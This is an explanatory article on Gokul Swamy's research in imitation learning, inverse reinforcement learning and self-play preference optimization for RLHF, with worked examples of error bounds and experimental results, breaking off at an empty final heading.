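# Gokul Swamy's work on imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences

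## Gokul Swamy and the problem of growing errors in imitation learning

Gokul Swamy is a machine-learning researcher who studies imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from examples of an expert's behaviour, and how to train language models from human judgements. Swamy was an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, and took a master's degree there with the robotics researcher Anca Dragan, according to TWIML AI's *Gokul Swamy*. Swamy then did a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, advised by J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell and Zhiwei Steven Wu. Stanford Data Science's *Gokul Swamy* lists summers at SpaceX, NVIDIA, Aurora, Microsoft and Google. Swamy defended the thesis on 20 April 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *RI PhD Thesis* (2026). Swamy's *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), the thesis, is about how an agent can learn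 more from less data when "good" behaviour is hard to specify.

Swamy explained the early results in a blog post on AIhub, a website about AI research, titled *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021). The TWIML AI podcast episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without RL with Gokul Swamy* (2023) covers later work on exploration and hidden causes. Bagnell, Wu and Swamy taught Carnegie Mellon's course 17-740, *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), whose website has lecture videos and notes, and Swamy has given a talk at Cornell on the value of reward models. The papers listed under Swamy's name in dblp, a bibliography of computer science, are technical. General searches turn up no writing by Swamy on AI risk or governance, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

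### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The controller of a self-driving car is a policy, and so is a language model, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). A trajectory is one full run of states and actions or, for a language model, one prompt with its complete answer. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a trajectory. Demonstrations are trajectories that an expert produced.

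Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. In the driving example of Swamy's post, an expert drives laps while instruments record the camera images, the steering angle and the pedals. Supervised learning then fits a function from image to action. The car never drives itself during training, and when it later does, a small steering error can bring it to a view of the road that no demonstration contains. Further errors are more likely there, so they compound. DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, needs an expert who stays available during training. After the car drives a lap, the expert labels each recorded image with the right action, and the policy trains on the old and new data together before the next lap.

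In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) is for cases where nobody has written down a reward function. It learns one from demonstrations, along with a policy that does well under it, usually by alternating between two steps. The first fits a reward function that scores the expert above the current learner, and the second uses RL to improve the learner under that reward function.

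Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune language models, starts from comparisons. People see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, meaning a learned function r that gives each answer a single score, and then use RL to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

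P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Single scores cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, a problem Swamy addressed in later work.

### Imitation as a game

In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu brought behavioral cloning, DAgger and inverse RL into one framework. They aim to make the imitation gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, small. This is hard because the learner never sees the reward.

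Their way round it is to match moments. A moment is the average of some function of behaviour, such as the car's mean distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose the learner matches the expert's average for every function in some class, and the true reward belongs to that class. Then the gap is zero, whichever function the true reward happens to be. Matching every function amounts to matching the worst one, which turns the problem into a game between two players. The learner picks a policy π to minimise the difference between its behaviour and the expert's, and a discriminator picks a function f to maximise it:

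min over π, max over f: (average of f on the learner's behaviour) − (average of f on the expert's behaviour).

The discriminators f that can be used depend on what the learner has access to. With a simulator or the real environment, the learner can produce its own trajectories, so f can compare whole runs and detect differences in where the learner ends up. With recorded data alone, f can only compare the learner's proposed action with the expert's at states the expert visited. If the learner can query the expert, f can make the same comparison at states the learner visited.

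The bounds follow from how much error each comparison can leave undetected. Let ε be the average mismatch per step that remains after training, measured by the discriminator that gives the largest mismatch on a fixed scale.

With a simulator, f represents the reward itself, so the imitation gap is a sum of H per-step differences. Each difference is of order ε, so the gap is at most of order εH.

When the learner has only data, f has to stand in for a Q-value, the total reward still to come after a given action in a given state. The performance difference lemma rewrites the gap between two policies as a sum, along the trajectories of one of them, of how much better or worse its actions are by the other's Q-values. Along the expert's trajectories, the sum uses the learner's Q-values, which can be as large as H because one action may decide the reward of every later step. The sum has H terms,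 each of order εH, so the bound becomes εH².

When the learner can query the expert, the lemma is applied along the learner's trajectories, using the expert's Q-values. Each term now measures how much one wrong action lowers performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Recoverability, μ, is a bound on that drop, and the imitation gap is at most of order εμH.

Two toy problems in the paper show what μ measures. In LOOP the learner can stray into a state that no demonstration covers, but the expert would be back in the right state after one step, so μ is 1. In CLIFF a wrong action drops the learner into a state that even the expert could not leave, so μ is as large as H. Drifting towards the edge of a lane is like the mistake in LOOP, and driving off a bridge is like the one in CLIFF.

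CLIFF also shows why expert data alone can be misleading. Suppose H = 100 and ε = 0.01, and a learner always takes the wrong action on the first step but agrees with the expert everywhere else. Its average disagreement over the expert's 100 states is only 0.01, but it falls at once and loses about 100 points. If a discriminator could also use simulated runs of the learner, the mismatch would be near 1, because the learner spends the whole run at the bottom of the cliff. To reduce that mismatch to 0.01, the learner would have to fall in only about one run in a hundred, for an average loss of about 1 point.

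| What the learner may use | Order of the imitation gap | H = 100, ε = 0.01, μ = 5 | Same ε and μ, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | εH² | 100 | 400 |
| Data and a simulator | εH | 1 | 2 |
| Environment and a queryable expert | εμH | 5 | 10 |

The three totals are not a ranking, because the formulas drop constant factors and ε measures a different mismatch in each row: disagreement over actions at the expert's states, a difference between whole runs, and disagreement over actions at the learner's states. A mismatch of 0.01 between whole runs may be far harder to reach than one of 0.01 at the expert's states. The table does support comparisons along each row. If ε and μ stay fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the worst case by four with data only and by two otherwise.

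To solve the games, Swamy and colleagues let one player follow a no-regret algorithm while the other responds as well as it can to the latest move. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They built one practical algorithm for each kind of access. AdVIL uses only data, and trains a discriminator on expert states faster than it trains the policy. AdRIL uses a simulator. It gives the expert's behaviour a reward of +1 and the learner's own past runs a small negative reward, then improves the policy by RL. DAeQuIL is DAgger with a loss function that a discriminator sets anew in each round.

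On simulated walking and running tasks, AdVIL performed about as well as behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, an earlier offline method, and used about a tenth of ValueDICE's computation. AdRIL beat GAIL, a well-known inverse RL method, on every task tested, and on one of them, HalfCheetah, it needed far less data than behavioural cloning. DAeQuIL's clearest success was on a toy task in which a drone flies through a forest. The expert swerved sometimes left and sometimes right; DAgger learned the average of the two and hit the first tree, while DAeQuIL learned to swerve. These results show that the algorithms work, but they are weak evidence about the H² penalty, because with enough data behavioural cloning also recovered the best policy on the walking and running tasks. Swamy and his co-authors took this as a sign that the learner hardly drifted from the expert's states.

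### Is interaction necessary and sufficient?

In the 2021 post, Swamy concluded from the bounds that having either a simulator or an expert to question is "both necessary and sufficient" for a learner to perform well. The claims of necessity and sufficiency each need a condition that the post leaves out.

Interaction with the expert is not sufficient in unrecoverable problems, such as those with a cliff. The 2021 paper proves that in such a problem an error rate of κ at a single state can produce a loss on the order of κH², even when the expert answers queries. To keep the loss linear, the learner would have to make ever rarer errors as the task grows longer. Swamy's thesis therefore restates the claim to say that interaction suffices when the structure of the problem allows recovery. The thesis also loosens the requirement for inverse RL, so that the expert need not be able to recover from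 the learner's mistakes. It is enough that some comparison policy performs about as well as the expert, and that the learner can find a policy that rarely disagrees with the comparison policy and makes only mistakes the comparison policy could recover from.

Learning with a simulator can also require much more search. In a tree with two branches at every step and a horizon of 100, matching whole runs may mean searching 2^100 paths, whereas choosing an action at each of the expert's states involves 200 options. The εH bound applies to the policy found at the end of that search, not to how long the search takes.

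The necessity half met a more serious objection. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavioural cloning can achieve linear growth with no interaction at all. Their version minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by the log of one over the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is the loss that developers already use to train language models on text. If each step pays at most 1 and the learner sees n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitation gap is at most

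8H · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

The proof counts errors per run instead of per step. If the learner departs from the expert at any point in a fraction p of runs, it loses at most pH. Minimising the log loss fits the probability of whole trajectories, which pushes p down at a rate that does not depend on the horizon. The cliff example shows how this fits with the 2021 bound. The learner that always errs on the first step gives zero probability to every demonstration, so log-loss training would never select it while a policy that copies the expert was available. Swamy and colleagues' result still holds, since they asked how much a policy can lose at a given per-step mismatch, while Foster and colleagues asked how good a policy can be learned from n demonstrations.

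Their linear bound assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert, that the expert is deterministic (always taking the same action in the same state), and that the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as a single neural network does, so that the class does not grow with H. Without shared parameters, the quadratic growth returns for offline learning, and DAgger can improve on it when mistakes are recoverable. If the expert is not deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with H², for interactive learners as well, unless a condition close to recoverability holds. Foster and colleagues also proved a matching limit under all three assumptions. No imitation algorithm, interactive or not, can beat order H/n on every problem, even when μ is 1.

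Their experiments mostly support this. With total reward rescaled to a fixed range, the loss from cloning did not grow with the horizon on a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the network needed to represent the expert became more complex as the sequences lengthened.

Swamy's main reply to the objection, given in the thesis, is that the two lines of work concern different settings. The thesis is mostly about misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy however much data it has. That is a fair account of the later papers, but it fits the 2021 paper poorly, because that paper assumes that the learner's class contains the expert. The post's claim of necessity therefore does not hold for imitation in general, and it remains open whether it holds for learners that cannot copy their expert.

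Such learners are common. A car's cameras may miss the hand gesture that a human driver reads at a junction, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates. For this setting, the thesis cites a follow-up by two of the objectors and others as showing that compounding errors are "unavoidable in general". The follow-up's findings are more qualified. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that log-loss cloning degrades under misspecification, with an error that can be about H times that of the best policy in the class, measured by a standard squared distance between distributions over whole sequences. But they also proved that a different estimator, using the same recorded data, avoids this growth entirely. That estimator is impractical to compute, and for a simple family of language models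 they showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to its guarantee. The recorded data therefore contain enough information to avoid the growth, and the case for interaction under misspecification rests on how hard it is to extract that information in a reasonable time.

The thesis has another reply, which concerns how to measure cost. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted the individual states that an expert labels, and proved that interactive methods can beat behavioural cloning by that measure. Their experiments on simulated control tasks support this as long as an interactive label costs only modestly more than a recorded one. The right unit depends on whether an engineer pays a person to correct a robot at particular moments or buys recordings of complete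 runs.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that Swamy co-authored, is the fullest treatment of the learner that cannot copy its expert. It first uses an earlier lower bound to show that, without further assumptions, such a learner may need a number of interactions exponential in H, even if it can query the expert. Learning efficiently therefore requires some extra structure.

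They propose a structure called approximate policy completeness. At a state the expert visited, the best possible action would improve on the learner's current policy by some amount, and the best policy in the learner's class may deliver only part of that improvement. The completeness error, ε_Π, is the shortfall averaged over the expert's states, in the worst case over all the learner's policies and all candidate rewards. It can be small even if the learner can't copy the expert, as long as the learner has another way of doing about as well.

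Their algorithm, GUITAR, is a form of inverse RL that uses expert resets: the learner starts its practice from states the expert visited, which spares it a search from the beginning of the task. With unlimited expert data, the imitation gap after T rounds of training is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/T),

where ε is now the error left by the RL step and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. More rounds shrink the last term. More practice shrinks the middle one, and an RL error of 1/H makes it linear in H. Nothing shrinks the first term, which reflects what the learner is able to do at all. It too is linear as long as ε_Π stays roughly constant when tasks get longer, but ε_Π can be as large as H, and then the quadratic growth is back. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which interaction works for an imperfect imitator, and leaves open how often real robots meet it.

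Expert states can also be the wrong place to practise. A robot that practises dunking a basketball from a position near the rim won't benefit if it cannot jump that high, and should learn a layup instead. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it is better to start from states that the best policy the learner can achieve would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but mediocre demonstrations from a robot of the same build may include many of the same states. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to solve a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. Across their experiments, practice from states the learner could reach worked better than practice from the expert's states.

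## Imitation with few demonstrations, hidden causes and little exploration

### Few demonstrations

The εH bound for a learner with a simulator assumes that the learner knows the expert's true averages. In practice, the learner estimates them from N demonstrations, and the estimates are noisy when N is small. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, worked out how much error this noise adds and how to reduce it.

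Suppose an expert always takes the same action, which leads to either of two places with equal probability. In ten demonstrations, the expert might reach the first place four times and the second six times. Behavioural cloning correctly copies the action. A moment-matching learner tries to reproduce the four-to-six split, so if another action leads to the second place more often, it will sometimes take that action, although the expert never did. But in a state that no demonstration covers, cloning has nothing to copy, whereas a moment-matching learner will favour an action that leads back to states the demonstrations cover.

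Replay estimation uses cloning to improve the averages before matching them. The algorithm clones a policy from half of the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator. It gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how reliable the cloned policy is there. It multiplies these weights along each run, so one doubtful state lowers the weight of everything after it. To estimate the expert's average, it combines the simulated runs, counted by their weights, with the other half of the demonstrations, which cover the remaining weight. In the example, the simulated runs repeat the expert's action hundreds of times, and the split comes out close to even. The algorithm then applies ordinary moment matching to the improved estimate.

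The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of states.

| Method | Order of the imitation gap | H = 100, N = 100 | H = 100, N = 1,000 | H = 100, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | H²/N | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Moment matching | H/√N | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Replay estimation | min(H^1.5/N, H/√N) | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Cloning does better than moment matching once N exceeds H². Replay estimation does at least as well as both, and no algorithm can beat its rate in the worst case. The number of states also matters, because it multiplies H²/N and H^1.5/N, while only its square root multiplies H/√N. With 100 states and 1,000 demonstrations, the guarantee for replay is about 32, the same as for moment matching, and it becomes better only when N exceeds H times the number of states. The rates also allow the expert's policy to change from step to step. When a policy shares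 its parameters across steps, the 2024 result of Foster, Block and Misra already gives log-loss cloning a guarantee that grows linearly with H, so replay offers less improvement.

For larger problems, the proof needs a learner that recovers the parameters of the expert's policy, which is harder than predicting the expert's actions. The experiments instead measured reliability more roughly, by how much several separately trained cloned policies disagreed. On a control task of about 1,000 steps, with 12 demonstrations, replay estimation nearly matched the expert while plain moment matching made little progress. Swamy and colleagues later tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code, which narrowed but did not close the gap on the noisy tasks.

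### Hidden causes

More demonstrations do not help if something unrecorded influenced the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. A gust pushes the drone to the left and, because it persists, also shifts the next recorded heading to the left. The recording contains positions and headings but not the wind, so regression wrongly learns to head further left when the drone is already on the left, even though the pilot was steering back towards the line.

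Suppose the pilot steers back by half of the drone's displacement, and a gust of size 1 moves the drone by 1 and adds 1 to the next recorded action. If the latest gust accounts for half of the variance in position, regressing action on position gives a slope of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the cloned policy does not correct its course.

The remedy comes from econometrics. An instrument is a quantity that influences the input of a regression but is independent of the hidden cause, and that affects the output only through the input. The drone's earlier position qualifies, because the gust had not yet arrived. Among all moments that share the same earlier position, the gusts average out to zero, so the average recorded action should equal the average action of the right policy:

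E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_(t−1)] = 0.

Imposing this condition in the example gives back the pilot's slope of −0.5.

The paper has two algorithms for doing so. DoubIL needs a simulator. It first clones a policy in the usual way, without correcting for the wind, and uses it to simulate a new next position from each recorded one. The new position includes the effect of a fresh gust, unrelated to the one in the recorded action, so a second regression from simulated position to recorded action no longer picks up the false link. With a single simulated position per action, the fresh gust would also shrink the slope, to −0.25 in the example. The objective in the theory avoids this by comparing averages over simulated positions. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy against an adversary, which uses the earlier position to predict the difference between the recorded action and the policy's.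 The policy changes until the adversary can no longer predict any of that difference.

Both bounds still grow with H², and both include a factor for how weak the instrument is. If gusts last longer, the algorithm must use an earlier position that they have not affected, and that position is less informative about the current one. In tests on a simulated lunar lander and two running robots, both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. The noise in those tests was artificial and was added to the action, as the theory assumes.

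A simulator alone does not solve the problem, because the recorded behaviour that the learner tries to match includes the effects of the wind. In the slides for *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy classed simulator-based methods such as GAIL as inconsistent here, meaning that they can miss the expert's policy even with unlimited data. DAgger is consistent because the expert answers its queries with the intended action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) derived the correlated-noise results as a special case of a framework that also allows for variables the expert can see but the learner cannot.

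*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) is about hidden variables of that sort. A learner should ignore the wind, but here the expert knows something useful that the learner has to work out during the run. In the paper's toy problem, one of five levers is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner does not know, but after each pull it sees a noisy signal of whether the lever was right.

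Suppose an expert pulls the correct one of five levers 90% of the time, and a signal of whether a pull was correct is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and gets a negative signal. If it counts only the signal, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls from 20% to about 10%, and it tries another. A learner trained offline has seen only the expert's histories, so it treats its own pull as the expert's. The expert is 36 times as likely to pull lever 1 when it is correct as when another given lever is, so despite the negative signal, the learner raises the probability to about 79%. A second pull and negative signal raise it to 98%. In the failing cases, offline learners kept pulling their first lever and were right in one run out of five, even after 2,000 steps.

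Engineers had seen this habit in driving systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Interaction helps because the learner trains on histories that contain its own mistakes. In the lever problem, the interactive learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information, while a small change in the noise levels could make a successful offline learner fail. The theory covers long runs in which the hidden fact eventually becomes clear and the learner can recover from early mistakes. In such runs, the interactive learner's average loss per step depends on the errors that remain late in the run, whereas the offline bound adds up errors from the whole run.

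Swamy and colleagues also hid the target speed from simulated running robots. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it worse on average, but DAgger showed no such sharp decline. These robot experiments did not test a method that has a simulator but no expert to query, so the support for that case is mainly theoretical.

### Exploration

A reward function learned by inverse RL can carry over to new situations, and the method has uses beyond imitation. Swamy's August 2023 TWIML AI interview covered a paper that uses it to learn safety constraints from demonstrations of several tasks, but the interview was mainly about the method's inefficiency. Standard inverse RL solves a full RL problem for every candidate reward, so the learner must repeatedly discover good behavior from scratch instead of doing the fairly easy task of copying an expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues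 set out to remove this repeated exploration in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

In a binary tree like the earlier one, but with depth 20 and a reward at only one leaf, a learner that starts from the root may have to try most of the roughly one million paths. It must search again whenever the candidate reward changes. Swamy and colleagues prove that standard inverse RL can need a number of interactions exponential in H even to bring the imitation gap below half of the best achievable total reward.

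With expert resets, which GUITAR later used, the learner in the tree only has to check two actions at each of the 20 states on the expert's path, or 40 in total.

MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. It first resets the learner to states that the expert visited at the last step and trains a policy there. For each earlier step, it tries random actions from the expert's states at that step and follows the policies it has already trained to the end of the run. The reward comes from a game against a discriminator, as in the 2021 framework. Keeping a policy for every step is unwieldy for long tasks. NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching) instead trains one policy for all steps. It picks a time at random, resets the learner to an expert state from that time, tries a random action and follows the current policy to the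 end. A no-regret algorithm then updates the policy on all the data so far.

For each time step of MMDP, or each round of NRMM, the number of interactions needed to reach error ε is at most of order

H³ · |A|² · log(|Π||F|/δ) / ε²,

where |A| is the number of actions, |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This is polynomial in H, but it is a loose bound for small problems. With H = 20, two actions and ε = 0.1, it comes to 3.2 million even without the logarithm, more than the number of paths in the tree. At H = 100 the same formula gives 400 million, against about 10^30 paths.

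Both algorithms can suffer from compounding error because they train the learner from the expert's states, which doesn't fully prepare it for the states its own mistakes will lead to. The imitation gap can reach order εH², and Swamy and colleagues show that this bound is tight. Cloning has a bound of the same form and needs no interaction, which raises the question of what the resets gain.

One example is a grid with three rows, where the expert stays in the middle row and the learner earns reward as long as it is in the top two. If H = 100 and the policy for the second step has a 10% chance of moving down, cloning teaches the first-step policy to go straight, as the expert did, and the learner loses about 10 points on average. MMDP trains the first-step policy by running the later policies after it. Because those policies sometimes slip, the first-step policy learns to move up, after which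 a slip does no harm. This advantage can disappear when a mistake is irreversible, such as falling off a cliff.

FILTER, the practical algorithm, starts the learner from an expert state with probability α and otherwise from the beginning of the task. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives roughly standard inverse RL. The imitation gap is at most the smaller of ε₁H² and ε₂H, where ε₁ is the training error from the expert's states and ε₂ is the error over whole runs. But no theorem bounds how quickly training on the mixture reduces either error, so FILTER has not been proven to be both fast and free of compounding errors.

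The experiments used 25 demonstrations on five simulated tasks. On the locomotion tasks, the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because behavioral cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found strong policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. The learner did best on locomotion when it started from expert states half the time, and in two large mazes, where exploration is hardest, when it always started from them.

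Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) disclose in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the strongest maze results also relied on mixing expert data into the learner's training, which the 2023 paper did not mention. In their own maze tests, FILTER scored zero without that addition. Expert resets alone therefore deserve less of the credit than the 2023 paper gave them.

### Practice without resets

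Most simulators can put a robot into any state, but a household robot cannot jump to the middle of a task with a pan already in its hand. Ren and colleagues looked for ways to keep the savings without resetting the real environment. They start from the observation that the learner never needs the best policy for a candidate reward. The discriminator picks rewards that rank the expert above the learner, and some quite different policy may score higher still. Chasing that policy wastes effort, and the target moves every round. It is enough to keep up with the expert on average. If a training method does so over T rounds, the imitation gap is at most

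(total shortfall against the expert over T rounds)/T + H · (regret of the reward player)/T,

and the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows.

HyPE meets this condition by training on a mixture of the learner's own runs and the expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations contain examples of success, so the learner does not have to find them by chance. HyPE uses no resets, but the proof that it is efficient requires strong assumptions about the functions that estimate future reward. HyPER learns a model of the environment from the same mixture and performs the expert resets inside that model. Its imitation gap can grow with H² times a term for the model's error, so it suits environments that are easy to predict.

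With 64 demonstrations on simulated locomotion tasks, HyPE and HyPER learned faster than FILTER, and HyPER needed only 150,000 steps in the environment, while the others had a million. In the large maze, HyPE did better than earlier interactive methods but worse than cloning. With real resets added, it did better than cloning. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and matched cloning's performance with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

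*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025), which Swamy co-authored, uses a learned model while acting, not only during training. Its system, SAILOR, starts from a diffusion policy, a cloned policy that produces a short plan of actions by gradually refining random noise. SAILOR learns three components from the demonstrations and the policy's own attempts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that scores how expert-like the predicted states are, and a critic that estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan.

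At each step the diffusion policy proposes a plan of eight actions. SAILOR samples 256 small corrections to the plan, simulates each corrected plan in the world model, and scores the results with the reward function and critic. It shifts its sampling towards the best corrections and repeats this six times, then carries out only the first action before planning again. The search is local because it adjusts an already reasonable plan. During training SAILOR also relabels recent runs with its corrected actions and trains the diffusion policy on them, similar to DAgger but with the search in place of a human expert.

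Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or fitting a tool into a slot, with three dataset sizes for each. In every case, it succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. The gap was especially large when demonstrations were scarce, which they attribute partly to rewards being simpler to learn than policies. On three tasks, they gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200, but it stopped improving at around 100 and still did worse than SAILOR. An inverse RL method without a world model also did worse, even with five times as much interaction as SAILOR.

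Success rates did not fall when Jain and colleagues raised the number of sampled corrections to eight times the training value, a test of the common worry that searching harder against a learned reward will find plans that score well but work badly. The comparison with cloning does favour SAILOR in one respect, because SAILOR used between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice in the environment as well as the demonstrations, and the diffusion policy did not use any such practice. The extra practice is worthwhile in a simulator, where it is easy to get, but on a physical robot it could take more effort than collecting the demonstrations it saves.

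## Self-play preference optimization: learning from preferences that conflict

The methods described so far imitate an expert with a single goal, but the comparisons used in RLHF come from many raters, who often disagree. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed learning from such comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), treats learning as a game that a policy plays against itself. Swamy did most of the work as a student researcher at Google Research.

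### Why a single score can fail

A reward model's scores always put the answers in a single order. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores r can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so a reward model must get at least one of these majority preferences wrong. Cyclic preferences like these are called intransitive.

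Swamy and colleagues also object to how reward models handle ties. If half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, the two answers should score the same. A small fitting error may put A slightly ahead, and a policy that maximises the score will then produce A almost every time, leaving half the raters dissatisfied. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, which reduces the effect but also preserves the starting model's biases.

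### The minimax winner

SPO replaces the score with a preference function P(x, y), which is twice the probability that x beats y, minus 1. It runs from −1 (x always loses) to 1 (x always wins). In the example, P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) are all 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The function is antisymmetric, meaning P(y, x) = −P(x, y).

A minimax winner is a mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. In the example, it gives each answer one third of the time. Against A, the mixture ties when it produces A, scores −1/3 when it produces B and +1/3 when it produces C, for an average of 0. It also averages 0 against B and C. A policy that always answers A would lose to C.

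A minimax winner always exists. In the game that defines it, a learner and an opponent each choose a mixture, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If the learner could see the opponent's mixture before choosing, it could copy it and score 0. By the minimax theorem, a learner that may randomise can guarantee just as much when it chooses first, so some mixture scores at least 0 against every opposing mixture.

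### One policy playing itself

The standard way to find such a mixture is to train two policies against each other with no-regret algorithms. This requires memory for two models and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If the two policies start out identical and use the same learning rule, each answer earns the same reward for either policy, because the preference function is antisymmetric. The policies therefore make the same update and stay identical in every round.

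The reward for an answer is then its average preference value against the policy's own current answers. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are:

- A: 0.3 × 1/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033
- B: 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 1/3 = −0.1
- C: 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.067

Hedge, a simple no-regret algorithm, multiplies each probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With η = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.516, 0.271 and 0.213. C grows by the largest proportion because it beats the most common answer. As C becomes more common, the reward for B, which beats C, rises. The policy therefore tends to circle around the even mixture, while its average over rounds approaches that mixture.

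The main theorem shows that after T rounds, the average policy is within 2Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner, where Reg(T) is the total reward lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The factor of 2 accounts for the two identical players. With Hedge choosing among |A| actions at each of H steps, the bound is 8H√(log|A|/T). For the three answers, with H = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 0.084, so no opponent beats the average policy in more than about 52% of comparisons. When one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, and the margins among the rest are no larger, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

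In practice, SPO samples a trajectory from the policy and uses the preference function to compare it with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. The average result is the trajectory's reward. SPO divides this reward equally among the H steps, updates the policy with an ordinary RL algorithm, and replaces the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one. Equal division does not change which policy is best, since the step rewards still add up to the same total, but a bad step gets as much credit as the good steps around it. A language model can't use such a queue, because answers to different prompts are not comparable. It has to produce at least two answers to each prompt, which are compared with each other.

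The theoretical guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical algorithm returns the single policy that did best in validation. When preferences are circular, the policy can cycle between answers during training, so a single saved policy may strongly favour one of them.

### Experiments with simulated preferences

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on fresh comparisons, using the same RL algorithm for both. The experiments on control tasks used 10 random seeds. A program generated all the preferences, and none of the tests involved human raters or a language model.

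The first test was a choice among three options with circular preferences. SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million steps, almost exactly matched the minimax winner, while training with a reward model pushed the policy towards a single option. A harder version used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each run lost to any other that finished up to 45 degrees further round a circle, and runs also did better by finishing further from the centre, up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, the minimax winner should finish in every direction equally often. During training, the Ant's finishing point moved round in full circles of about that radius. The average over training was right, but this movement suggests that the policy at any one moment favoured a particular direction.

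SPO learned as fast as a reward model or faster even when preferences were computed from a known reward, the setting that should suit a reward model best. It used about 1 million comparisons to the reward model's 2.5 million. When the experimenters flipped some of the labels at random, SPO kept up on some tasks but was noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, whereas SPO passes them directly to the policy. This weakness matters in practice because human raters also make mistakes.

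In the last test, a robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total reward in the final quarter of the run below a limit. SPO consistently learned to go fast early and slow down later, while the reward model often did poorly. But that reward model scored each step from the current state and action alone, so it could not represent a rule about one part of the run. A model that scored whole trajectories could have, so the result is evidence against step-by-step scoring but not against scoring in general.

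### What a reward model computes instead

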